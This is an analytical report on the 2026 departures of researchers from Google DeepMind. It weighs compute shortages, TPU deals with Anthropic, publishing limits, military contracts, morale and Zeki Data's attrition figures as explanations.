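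CNBC reported in August that Google divides its capacity among research, products and cloud customers years in advance, but that priorities can change with little notice. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* attributes this to a single CNBC source. It also says "many" researchers were frustrated, while Income Magazine's *Google îşi extinde imperiul AI, dar pierde cercetătorii care l-au construit*, a Romanian summary of the CNBC report, says only that some were.

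Planning years ahead suits a customer with a contract better than it suits a researcher, who can't know in 2024 which idea will look promising in 2026. Exploratory research is also the easiest use of chips to cut, since no customer will complain. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory has 100,000 chips, with 90,000 for its main model and 10,000 for researchers' own experiments. If the main model needs 5% more chips than planned, the researchers lose 4,500, or 45% of their share.

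### What former researchers told Bloomberg

In the summer of 2025 Dai, then a researcher in Google's AI laboratory, photographed a board game he was playing and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor its rivals could tell him. Dai wanted to build AI that understood images better, but after discussing the idea with colleagues he quickly concluded that he would never get enough computing power for it at Google. He left to found Elorian, a startup that works on visual reasoning. Bloomberg's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) reported this on 18 May, five weeks before the news about Adler and Pritzel.

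Dai did not say that anyone had formally refused him. He thought the leading laboratories felt they had to build the best coding model because they saw it as the way to human-level AI. In his view, this made an experimental project about pictures hard to justify. Researchers who wanted more chips therefore tended to choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini.

Before the 2023 merger, Google Brain gave each researcher credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where prices rose and fell with demand. Colleagues pooled credits and used one another's while the owners slept or were on holiday, so a small group could run a fairly large experiment without persuading a manager. Google still has a pool of computing power for individual researchers, but Dai said it becomes tight whenever a large model is in training. In 2024, Google paused some research projects for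 about three months because of one such training run, and some people gave up on their work.

Anna Goldie's case suggests that the number of chips was not always the main complaint. Google offered her more computing power to stay at DeepMind, but she left and co-founded Ricursive Intelligence, which has raised $335 million. She told Bloomberg that her company had obtained about as much computing power as Google had offered her. But she had more control, because she no longer had to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission". Dai also valued knowing that nobody could take away capacity he had paid for.

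Antonoglou's complaint is the closest to Adler's field. He worked on Gemini and thought Google was giving too little computing power to post-training, which coding depends on heavily. He and Misha Laskin believed in reinforcement learning but weren't sure Google would pursue it. They left in 2024, before Google moved at least partly toward their view by increasing this kind of training for Gemini 2.5.

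These accounts are first-hand and on the record, so they are better evidence than most of what the press wrote about the departures. But a founder recruiting staff has an interest in saying that startups have plenty of chips. Dai's account is more believable because he admitted that he looks for people who are used to working with limited resources. None of the former employees Bloomberg quoted had left for Anthropic or OpenAI, so their accounts are better evidence of why people start companies than of why they join a rival.

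### What Google promised Anthropic

Some researchers were particularly annoyed that the chips they wanted were going to a competitor. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025) announced a very large order, and bigger deals followed. Anthropic's prospectus later gave the dollar value of its commitments, and Parekh (2026) sets out the figures in *AI: Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic*.

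| When it was public | Terms | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Up to one million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars, with well over a gigawatt due in 2026 | Anthropic |
| By May 2026 | Investment by Google of up to $40 billion, with five gigawatts of TPU capacity over five years | The Next Web |
| By May 2026 | A further 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, through the chip company Broadcom | The Next Web |
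| October 2026 | $161.2 billion in five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom, and $114.5 billion committed to Google Cloud | Parekh |

Gigawatts here measure the electrical power that a set of chips needs. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A million TPUs would make more than 110 groups of the size Google used to train Gemini 2.5. The Next Web counts the million chips as part of the $40 billion investment deal, but Anthropic had already announced them in October 2025.

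Anthropic also estimated that it might spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. Parekh puts the total at about $400 billion, roughly half of Anthropic's computing commitments. That total may be too high, because the prospectus doesn't specify how much of the $114.5 billion is for TPUs.

Most of this capacity had not reached Anthropic when Adler and Pritzel decided to leave. Google delivered its first TPU systems to customers' data centres only in the second quarter of 2026. Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, expected Google to sell 0.3 gigawatts of systems in the second half of the year and 3.2 gigawatts in 2027, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. System sales can therefore explain very little of the queue for chips in June. Rented capacity is a more likely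 explanation, since Anthropic was already receiving about a gigawatt of it that year.

Future TPU sales could still influence a researcher deciding where to spend the next few years. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) estimated that Google would sell Anthropic more than 20% of all the TPUs it shipped between July 2026 and the end of 2027, on top of those it rented out. It also argued that the terms of these deals were poor for DeepMind, because Google had signed long contracts without the option of taking capacity back for its own researchers. Meta and SpaceX, by its account, keep that option when they rent out spare capacity.

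### Why Google profits from a rival that hires its staff

Google earns money from Anthropic as a supplier and as a shareholder. Nowak forecast $84 billion of TPU system sales across all customers in 2027, at a gross margin of 30%, or about $25 billion in gross profit. Renting is also profitable. Google Cloud's operating income was $11.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $3.6 billion a year earlier. Kan and colleagues add that Claude has helped Google's cloud platform for businesses, which offers Anthropic's models alongside Gemini.

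Google's stake of about 14% in Anthropic was worth roughly $210 billion at the price of Anthropic's stock market listing. Some of the money Google invests in Anthropic comes back to it, because Anthropic spends heavily on Google's chips. Even so, Google will earn income if Claude beats Gemini, which it wouldn't if the winner were a company it neither owned a share of nor supplied.

But Google's stake in Anthropic is poor compensation for losing staff. If Adler and Pritzel made Anthropic worth $10 billion more, Google's share of the gain would be $1.4 billion, while Google would bear the whole cost of any harm to Gemini. The profits explain why Google keeps supplying Anthropic, but they don't mean Google is content to lose people to it.

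Some investors would accept a weaker Gemini. Dan Niles, a Google shareholder, said existing models were good enough for 90% of the work people need done, according to The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips*. A researcher who wants to build the best model could reasonably see that attitude as a reason to leave, even if they had enough chips for the current year.

### Pichai's "first priority"

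Pichai rejected the idea that Google neglected DeepMind. He called securing computing power for frontier models the company's "first priority" and said Google's leaders made sure the lab had what it needed to build them. Google told Bloomberg it had a "rigorous, ongoing process" for balancing the needs of customers and users against long-term research.

Google's behaviour partly supports him. It turned away cloud customers and gave up revenue, which it probably would not have done if paying customers always came first. In July, Pichai also told investors that Google had begun its most ambitious pretraining run yet, for Gemini 4, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud's record results can't quiet concerns on AI spending*.

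Kan and colleagues concluded the opposite in August, that the cloud business had won the contest for chips. They compared their estimate of Gemini's annual revenue, $12 billion, with the nearly $200 billion a year they expected from outside sales of computing by the end of 2027. The comparison understates Gemini's value, because Gemini also improves Search and other products whose revenue Google counts elsewhere. Still, it suggests that the head of the cloud business can make a strong case for the next batch of chips.

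Pichai and the frustrated researchers can both be right, because giving DeepMind priority mostly means giving Gemini priority. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, told Bloomberg that some people at top laboratories work on language models even if their real interests lie elsewhere. Working on the big training run offers chips, promotion and a share of the credit, while those who stay out of it may get no chips at all. A new run on the scale of Gemini 4 would widen this gap. By this reasoning, the shortage should have hurt people like Dai more than Adler and Pritzel, who worked on Gemini.

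### How Noam Shazeer lost computing power

Even a Gemini leader's team could lose computing power. Shazeer was one of Gemini's leaders, and Google had paid billions to bring him back, but he had to tell one of his teams in a note that Google had reduced the team's computing power to favour another project. Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley*, described the note in the Wall Street Journal in October and wrote that he left for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

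The cut is probably the transfer Love reported in June, to a London pretraining team, though the Journal's "another project" could be something else. Love thought the aim was collaboration, but she also said computing power "can be very political within Google", so it is risky to accept the official purpose of any transfer without question.

Shazeer left after the cut, which may well have contributed to his decision, since someone who leads a model and can't protect his own project has reason to doubt his authority. But people rarely arrange a senior job at a rival in a few days, and he may have been talking to OpenAI before he lost the chips. Managers may also have suspected he was leaving and moved the capacity to a team that was staying. There is no good way to choose between these accounts without knowing when the cut was made and when he first talked to OpenAI.

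Moving chips between two pretraining projects is also a separate problem from selling them to Anthropic, because Google would have had to choose between Shazeer's project and the London team even without cloud customers. A larger supply would have made that choice easier, though.

### Does the explanation fit Adler and Pritzel?

The day after Bloomberg's report on the two men, The Next Web called computing power "the other half of the calculation", alongside money. It cited no one who knew why either man was leaving. It argued that Google's researchers had to queue for chips, that a researcher who can't run experiments will listen to other offers, and that Adler and Pritzel had accepted one. Each step is plausible, but the same argument would apply to any researcher who left Google that year, even one who had enough chips.

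The Shazeer episode may count against the idea that a shortage of computing power drove Pritzel out. The capacity went to a pretraining team in London, where Pritzel worked on pretraining. If he belonged to that team, he was about to have more computing power when he decided to leave. His team has never been named, so he could have worked on Shazeer's project from London or on something else. Based on the little that is public, though, he is more likely to have been on the team that gained capacity. He also left shortly before Google announced its largest pretraining run, which would be an odd time for a pretraining researcher to leave for lack of chips.

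The case is somewhat stronger for Adler. In August insiders said that limited computing power had held back Google's work on coding. Bloomberg's *Google's internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026) reported that, in April, a former employee had said engineers using Google's internal AI coding tools often ran into capacity limits. Those engineers were using finished models, while Adler was building models, so they may have drawn on different pools of chips. Training a coding agent also takes a great deal of capacity. But coding had become one of Google's most urgent projects by the spring, with Sergey Brin personally involved, and Adler's share of the chips may have been growing.

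It is also uncertain whether either man would have more computing power at Anthropic. The company rents its chips, and its researchers share them with Claude's customers. Clark and colleagues report that Anthropic even worked with Elon Musk's company, a bitter rival, to secure more capacity. Anthropic does have fewer competing uses for its chips, because it has no search engine and no cloud business that rents chips to other laboratories. Coding is also central to its revenue, so a coding researcher there would rarely have to argue that the work matters.

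Fortune (2026) wrote that Adler and Pritzel followed John Jumper, their colleague from AlphaFold, which would explain why they chose Anthropic even if they had no complaint about chips. They may now be training Claude on TPUs, the same kind of hardware they used for Gemini. Anthropic has committed so much money to TPUs that it has a particular reason to recruit people from Google who have experience with them.

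## What other reasons did departing DeepMind staff give?

Neither Jonas Adler nor Alexander Pritzel has publicly explained why he left. Other people who left DeepMind, and some who stayed, have given reasons including lost independence, limits on publishing, exhaustion and Google's work for the US military. Those who gave reasons under their own names mostly wrote about publishing or military contracts. The complaints about morale and London come largely from anonymous staff, many of whom still worked at Google and were explaining other people's decisions.

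### Power moving from London to California

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan in August that power was shifting from London, where DeepMind began, to Google's headquarters in Mountain View. They were reacting to that month's handover of leadership from Demis Hassabis, who works in London, to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works in Mountain View. One engineer called the handover a "small step" in a longer trend and said many colleagues were upset at losing some of DeepMind's separate identity.

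Google disputed this. Its spokesperson said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. This is only a partial answer, because a laboratory can stay where it is and still lose control over its work.

Adler's and Pritzel's plans to leave became public six weeks before the reorganisation, so the reorganisation itself can't have been their reason, though rumours of a shift had circulated for months. Nolan mentions the two men in the same sentence as the "background pressure" that staff felt from California, but none of the people she quotes says this pressure drove them out.

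On 24 June the AI researcher Lucas Beyer remarked, without giving a reason, that the recent leavers were mostly long-time Londoners. That is true of Adler, Pritzel and John Jumper, but if the three AlphaFold colleagues left as a group, the pattern would look the same even if none of them was unhappy with Google's headquarters in Mountain View.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. Google had just moved computing power to a pretraining team in London, where Pritzel was based, and pretraining was his field. Anthropic's headquarters are in San Francisco, so someone who objected to decisions being made in California would be unlikely to join it for that reason. The explanation fits Adler slightly better, since Kavukcuoglu was directly involved in Google's coding effort.

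### Tighter rules on publishing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review for papers that might expose weaknesses in Google's products or give away valuable techniques. Some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI had to wait six months. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to protect its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

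A month earlier, Nicholas Carlini had left DeepMind for Anthropic over the difficulty of publishing research. He studies how to attack AI systems so that others can learn to defend them. Carlini (2025) wrote in *Career Update* that getting papers approved had become much harder since he joined Google Brain in 2018. He said he had kept publishing only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say", although to outsiders he seemed to have no trouble. He blamed DeepMind's leadership and praised his colleagues and immediate managers.

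Carlini wanted research on security flaws to be open by default, and he wanted papers free of publicity language and lawyers' hedging. He kept the details of his complaints private, so outsiders can't judge whether Google held up a particular paper unreasonably. But his account is first-hand, and he published it before the Financial Times described the new rules, which makes both his account and the newspaper's more believable.

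The restrictions were part of a broader shift towards products. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Tom Hurd, whose company Zeki Data tracks researchers' careers, thinks the publication rules weakened DeepMind's appeal, because its recruitment worsened at about the same time. This is weak evidence, since pay, competition and Google's standing in the AI race were also changing.

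Adler and Pritzel both joined DeepMind long before 2023, but Anthropic was a poor choice if they wanted to publish more. Carlini explained that Anthropic treats safety work as research to be shared but keeps its methods for training the best models and designing products to itself. Moving there could give him more freedom to publish, but it probably wouldn't do the same for a specialist in coding or pretraining.

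### The end of the AlphaFold team

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team and reassigned most of the original authors over the previous year. DeepMind confirmed the moves, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Some authors moved to projects built around Gemini, and others to enzyme design, nuclear fusion, genomics or Isomorphic Labs. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's work on AI for science, said that for nine years DeepMind had assigned teams to "grand challenges" with concrete goals, and that "the strategy has evolved". DeepMind was now also building general systems on top of Gemini to assist scientists and eventually automate some of their work.

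Estimates of how many AlphaFold authors left differ widely. The Financial Times found that nearly a quarter of DeepMind's full-time authors on the original AlphaFold papers had left. Zeki counted 13 of 29 named authors on the AlphaFold 2 paper, or 45%. The paper has 34 authors, so Zeki must have left some out. Zeki may also have counted people who moved to Isomorphic Labs without leaving Alphabet.

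The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* placed the breakup less than a year after the Nobel Prize, which made it look more abrupt than it was. The prize came in October 2024, about 21 months earlier. A DeepMind spokesperson also said many of the moves were more than a year old, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*.

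The scientists Scientific American interviewed thought the decision was sensible. John Moult, who co-founded the CASP test that AlphaFold dominated, called it "not surprising", since DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear endpoint and reached it. Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard, asked, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" Moult added that prediction programs still fail on proteins that switch between several shapes. Commercial concerns were reportedly a factor too. Hassabis had caused friction inside Google by making AlphaFold widely available for free, because it brought prestige but little direct revenue.

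The Financial Times also reported that Adler and Jumper had moved earlier in 2026 to "Code Strike", the group Google assembled to catch up in coding. This is the best evidence of what Adler was doing before he left, and it shows that the two men were working together again only months before both chose Anthropic. Jumper had been working on one of Gemini's weakest points, which commentators who treated his exit as a loss to biology missed.

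It is not publicly known whether either of them wanted the transfer. Adler had already worked on Gemini for about two years, so the transfer did not take him away from protein research. If he disliked coding, he probably would not have joined the company best known for it, unless Anthropic hired him for science. That is possible, since Anthropic launched Claude Science, a product for biology and drug discovery, earlier in the year.

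A DeepMind employee told the Financial Times that the three departures had "sparked surprise internally". If so, the men had probably not complained much in the office, and colleagues who later told reporters why the men left may have been guessing.

### Burnout and the feeling of being behind

The four current and former staff Nolan interviewed for her 10 August article all said that playing catch-up for the second time in under five years had hurt morale. One engineer had been working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time". The engineer thought Google had "dropped the ball a little bit" on coding in the summer of 2025, when it was busy protecting its search business and trying to beat ChatGPT. Months passed before the company noticed, and the engineer said the effort to recover then became political.

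Half a dozen current and former employees described low morale at Google in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, published in late July. "We're behind," one said. Some blamed the low morale on Google's military work, and others on always being a step behind competitors.

Several people also complained about leadership. A former employee told Nolan that Hassabis was "known but not seen". Alex Turner, the safety researcher who resigned in June, told Axios on the record that Hassabis lacked the steady internal presence that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei seemed to have with their staff. Turner had his own quarrel with Hassabis, and he knew OpenAI and Anthropic only from outside. Google said Hassabis was often in the London office, visited Mountain View regularly and covered both time zones.

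Google denied that poor morale had held back its models but admitted that it needed to improve in coding and agents, which supports the engineers' main claim. Their other claims are harder to assess because at most ten people spoke to the two outlets for these articles, fewer if anyone spoke to both, and unhappy staff have more reason to contact a reporter. Their accounts are also much more reliable on their own exhaustion than on why someone else resigned.

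Adler's team was at the centre of the effort to catch up, so he may well have been tired. A long garden leave would help with that, but moving to a competing laboratory would do little. The move would help much more with frustration at being behind, since Code Strike was trying to catch up with Anthropic.

### The Pentagon agreement

Turner resigned over Google's April 2026 agreement to supply Gemini for classified military work. When the news broke, he wrote that Google had accepted that it could not veto particular uses and had promised to change its safety filters at the government's request (Fortune, 2026).

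His essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* is the most detailed account by anyone who resigned that year. In January, after federal agents had shot two people dead, he first objected to Google's sales of cloud services to US immigration agencies. He turned to military use of AI when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to drop their limits on it. He reasoned that Google would not care if 100 ordinary engineers quit but might listen to ten who were hard to replace, or to one. He had in mind Jeff Dean, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

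About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition to Dean. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for a review body with seven seats, two of them for Google's cloud business. The body would have had no power to block contracts, but a yearly report to all AI staff would have disclosed any case where Google's leaders overruled its advice. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. By Turner's account, he never got their assessment, and Google signed the contract.

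Hundreds of employees also signed an open letter to Pichai. Nolan says more than 580 signed, after the deal. Turner, who signed it, says over 600 did and that he added his name the weekend before the news broke. Turner's timing is more likely, since he describes the letter as asking Pichai to refuse such contracts.

Many of these people saw the agreement as the end of Google's longer retreat from its own limits on AI use. In 2018, after protests over a Pentagon drone project, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms. It removed those limits in February 2025, in a post Hassabis co-wrote. Turner does credit Google with a review process that sometimes works, because the company apparently stopped bidding for a drone contract.

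Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned in October over current military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She had been using AI to cut the energy that the electricity grid wastes, work she came to describe as "building the nice face of the devil" (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). Her objections included Project Nimbus, a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion that Google and Amazon hold with Israel.

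Axios' anonymous sources said the Pentagon agreement came up often in exit interviews. Google denied that people were leaving in large numbers because of it. Both can be true, because someone leaving mainly for better pay or a stronger model may still mention the agreement, which is a more comfortable reason to give an employer.

Anthropic was an obvious destination for anyone who left Google over its Pentagon agreement. It had refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk and ordering the military to stop using its products. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted terms similar to Google's, so the agreement is a poor explanation for Noam Shazeer's move to OpenAI. It could reasonably explain Adler's and Pritzel's move to Anthropic, but neither is known to have commented on it.

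### The union campaign

Other opponents of the military work stayed and tried to form a union. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked Google to recognise them as representatives of about 1,000 DeepMind staff in London. The unions gave management ten working days to agree, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*. Google declined but offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service, AFP reported in *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*.

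The talks went badly, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot, according to a WIRED story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union said management had treated the meetings as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A DeepMind spokesperson said the company had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

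The organisers want the right to refuse work they object to on ethical grounds, such as work on technology that lets armies automate killing. According to Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, DeepMind's lawyers argue that a union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. She expected a vote soon and said 1,200 staff would be covered, though the unions still had to convince the committee that they had enough support.

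The campaign is good evidence of discontent in the office where Adler and Pritzel worked, but weak evidence of why people left, because its members hoped to change Google by staying. Liguori joined the union effort but later resigned when she could no longer find the motivation to work there. No public account connects Adler or Pritzel with the campaign.

### Why some of them chose Anthropic

Carlini spent several months choosing between Anthropic, a new security nonprofit and a university. He thought he could do the most good at a company that trains large models, where he could influence their design before release. He also considered himself better at technical work than at advising others, and a job would be easier to quit than a nonprofit that had taken donors' money. These are reasons to join a large laboratory, but not Anthropic in particular.

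He seems to have chosen Anthropic because of more than 20 hours of conversations with its staff, from founders to junior researchers. They shared his view that safety research should be public. He admitted that he had received assurances other recruits might not get. He committed himself for only a year and wrote, "Never trust a company completely."

Arthur Conmy also cited safety, pointing to Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Conmy and Carlini were choosing where to do safety research, so their reasons don't apply to someone hired from a coding or pretraining team.

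Amodei may be part of the attraction. The former DeepMind employee quoted by Nolan compared Hassabis unfavourably with "the way people talk about Dario". A current employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic's staff were "Dario-pilled", and did not mean it as a compliment.

### What people who leave are free to say

When Liguori resigned, she published a DeepMind employment contract that forbade researchers to share negative opinions of the company for the rest of their lives. Google has since said that it does not apply the restriction to former employees, and it has changed the contracts of new recruits, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Researchers want it to amend the old contracts too, and Steinhorn reports that the company is considering it.

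Adler and Pritzel made their plans in June, months before Liguori's campaign. If their contracts contained the clause, they had a legal reason to keep any criticism private. The clause may also have distorted the public record, because people with a strong moral objection are the most likely to risk breaching it, while people who left for a larger share award have little reason to write an essay about leaving. The clause would not have stopped either man from praising Anthropic, but neither is known to have done so.

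## Do the figures show an exodus?

In the summer of 2026 Google DeepMind was still hiring about two researchers or engineers for each one who left, so it was not shrinking. But that ratio was down from about 12 to one in 2023, and Anthropic had since become the most common destination for those who left. The public figures don't show whether DeepMind's staff had become more likely to leave, because Google has not published an attrition rate and outside analysts have mostly measured other things.

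### What would count as an exodus

"Exodus" could mean that a larger share of the staff is leaving than before, that more people are leaving than arriving, or that a laboratory has lost a few people it can't replace. Any of these can happen without the others. A laboratory that loses 3% of its staff a year and hires twice as many is growing, but it is in trouble if that 3% includes everyone who knows how to run its largest training jobs. Staff counts can show a rise in attrition or a net loss, but not whether the people who left can be replaced.

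A rough baseline comes from SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that analyses hiring data, which found attrition of about 9%, presumably per year, among engineers at 12 large technology companies, including Alphabet.

The number of departures also varies by chance, even when the underlying rate stays the same. An imaginary laboratory with 2,000 researchers, 5% of whom leave each year, would lose an average of 25 per quarter. If they decide independently, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{25} = 5$, and about 19 quarters in 20 will have between 15 and 35 departures. Four extra departures like those of June would bring an average quarter to 29, well within that range. More than 35 departures in a quarter, or high numbers for several quarters in a row, would be better evidence of a real rise. Researchers often leave in groups, so real counts vary more and the threshold should be higher than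 35.

### What Zeki Data measured

The most detailed figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical talent. It gave its analysis to *Fortune*, and Nolan published the main results on 27 August 2026. Zeki followed 20,900 people at ten companies, using public information it had compiled that month. It counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers and similar staff, and left out managers, executives, interns and people in non-technical or customer-facing jobs.

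Noam Shazeer and John Jumper were vice presidents, so Zeki may have excluded them from its count. Jonas Adler, a principal research scientist, and Alexander Pritzel, also a researcher, were the kind of employee the study covers.

Zeki's main measure is the arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people hired divided by the number who leave in the same period. In the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring only about two. In 2025 the ratio was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic.

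A ratio above 1 to 1 means a workforce is growing, so by this count DeepMind had no net loss. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) found that Tesla, Bloomberg and Walmart were losing engineers faster than they hired them that year, while Google as a whole was hiring well over the number it lost.

The fall from 12 to 2 is large, but neither figure is very reliable. Zeki compiled its data in August, so its latest figure covers only part of a quarter. Figures for a single quarter are also noisy, which makes them hard to compare with other companies' full-year figures.

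The starting ratio of 12 to 1 may be misleading too. It comes from the second quarter of 2023, and Google announced the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain that April. If Google Brain researchers changed the employer on their public profiles to Google DeepMind, and Zeki counted them as new hires, the ratio would be far too high. Nolan doesn't report how Zeki handled the merger.

Departures were also unusually rare in DeepMind's earlier years, so almost any later change in retention would look like a decline. In Fortune (2026), Kahn recalled that the laboratory once bragged that nobody ever left.

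### How the ratio can fall when no more people leave

A ratio of hires to exits depends on both numbers. The table shows three possible years at the imaginary laboratory of 2,000 people.

| Year | Hires | Exits | Ratio | Attrition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast hiring, few exits | 1,200 | 100 | 12 to 1 | 5% |
| Hiring slows | 200 | 100 | 2 to 1 | 5% |
| More people leave | 1,200 | 600 | 2 to 1 | 30% |

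The ratio is 2 to 1 in both of the last two rows. In one, staff are just as likely to stay as before, but the company has cut its recruitment. In the other, almost a third of the staff have left. A reader can't tell from the ratio alone which has happened.

A growing laboratory loses more people each year even if its attrition rate stays the same. Zeki found that DeepMind's research and engineering staff had grown by 27% a year, a rate that doubles a workforce in about three years. With twice the staff, a laboratory would have twice as many leavers, and if it still hired the same number of people each year, its ratio of hires to leavers would fall from 12:1 to 6:1.

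Zeki's growth figure also gives a clue to what happened at DeepMind. If $a$ is the yearly attrition rate and $r$ is the ratio of hires to exits, the workforce grows each year by

$$g = a(r - 1)$$

When $r$ is 2, growth equals attrition. If DeepMind was still growing by 27% a year in the summer of 2026, 27% of its technical staff must have been leaving each year, three times SignalFire's rate for engineers at large companies. It is much more likely that growth had slowed, which means DeepMind was hiring fewer people relative to its size than it used to. Slower hiring therefore probably explains a good part of the fall.

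That may not be the whole explanation. With 12 hires for every departure, 9% attrition would mean that the laboratory doubled in size in a year. Attrition in 2023 was therefore probably well below 9%, unless the merger inflated the number of hires. If it has since moved towards the normal rate for large technology companies, more people are leaving than before, but the earlier rate was unusually low.

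### Where the leavers went

Zeki found that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. At least 60% went to a competitor, compared with four of the ten well-known people whose departures became public that year. Press coverage of famous founders may have made moves to rivals look less common than they were.

These are shares of the people who left, so they don't show how many left. If the imaginary laboratory lost 100 of its 2,000 researchers in a year, 25 of them, including Adler and Pritzel, would go to Anthropic. That is a little over 1% of the staff.

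Anthropic's growth accounts for some of this. Its research and engineering staff had been growing by 152% a year, according to Zeki, and a company expanding that quickly will hire many people from every large employer in its field. Its ratio of 22 to 1 has a similar explanation. OODA Loop, a technology news site, relayed SignalFire's warning not to expect established companies such as Google and Meta to grow as fast as young ones.

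### Losing ground in Europe

DeepMind's position in recruitment has weakened. Its share of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa dropped from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, the steepest fall Zeki recorded for any major AI laboratory in any region. The French AI company Mistral and Anthropic gained the most.

DeepMind's falling share of hires can overstate the fall in its hiring. Zeki found that research and engineering hiring across the sector had grown by 23% a year since 2022. If hiring in this region grew at the same rate for three years, 100 hires would have become 186. DeepMind's hires would then have fallen by roughly 30%, from 49 to about 35, while its share fell by more than 60%. Much of the fall in share would have come from new competitors creating jobs.

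Even so, a 30% drop in hiring during a boom is poor, and it fits the evidence that slower recruitment pulled down the global ratio. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said DeepMind "had the crown in Europe forever" and that its lead eroded from a very high base. This meant that London researchers like Adler and Pritzel, who once had one obvious employer, now had several. Having more options can make leaving easier even if the old employer is no worse than before.

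### Did DeepMind lose language-model specialists?

Zeki reported a "net loss" of specialists in large language models and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text. These specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left over 12 months and 15.6% of those who joined. If this meant that DeepMind had fewer such specialists than a year earlier, it would be the most worrying finding in the study, because Gemini depends on their expertise.

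But the percentages are shares of two groups of different sizes. If two people join for each one who leaves, then for every 100 departures, about 19 language-model specialists leave and 31 join, so DeepMind gains 12. It would have ended the year with fewer specialists only if fewer than about 1.23 people joined for each one who left ($19.2 / 15.6 \approx 1.23$). Nolan gives no ratio for the full 12 months, but nothing she reports suggests one that low.

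Zeki found that DeepMind's newcomers were less concentrated in language models than its leavers. Hiring for robotics and scientific research, where Zeki says the laboratory is gaining ground, would produce that result. DeepMind may still have lost experience that the figures don't show, because a veteran of several Gemini training runs and a new graduate each count as one specialist.

### Why Zeki counted 29 AlphaFold authors

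Zeki counted 13 departures among 29 AlphaFold 2 authors, but the paper lists 34. Four of the five left out worked at DeepMind, and the fifth was presumably Martin Steinegger in Seoul, the only author from outside the company.

Zeki's figure of 29 may come from an earlier list. *AlphaFold 2* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the slides for a talk about their entry in the CASP14 contest, lists 30 people, and all but Steinegger were at DeepMind. The paper added four more DeepMind authors the next year. Zeki may instead have started from the paper and removed some senior people, since its study leaves out managers and executives. Removing Demis Hassabis and three others would also give 29. Zeki has not publicly explained the number.

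Including the four missing authors would change Zeki's figure of 45% modestly, to 39% (13 of 33) if all four stayed or 52% (17 of 33) if all four left.

Any of these sounds like the collapse of a team, but the paper came out in July 2021, and five years is a long time. At an attrition rate of 9%, the share who would have left after five years is

$$1 - 0.91^5 \approx 38\%$$

or about 11 of 29 people. Zeki found 13. By this standard the AlphaFold authors left only slightly more often than ordinary engineers at large technology companies. The comparison is rough, because 9% is a recent figure and the rate may have been different earlier in the decade.

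The Financial Times's lower figure, nearly a quarter, came from a longer list of names, which covered more than one AlphaFold paper, according to The Decoder. Oriol Vinyals, another AlphaFold 2 author, announced his departure after the newspaper's count but in the month that Zeki compiled its data.

The timing of the departures is much more unusual than their total number. A team of 29 people with 9% annual attrition would lose about 0.05 people a week on average. If people decide independently, the chance that three or more leave in a particular week is roughly 1 in 50,000. That overstates how surprising June was, because people noticed this team only after the departures. A company with 100 such teams would have about an even chance of seeing at least one such week in five years.

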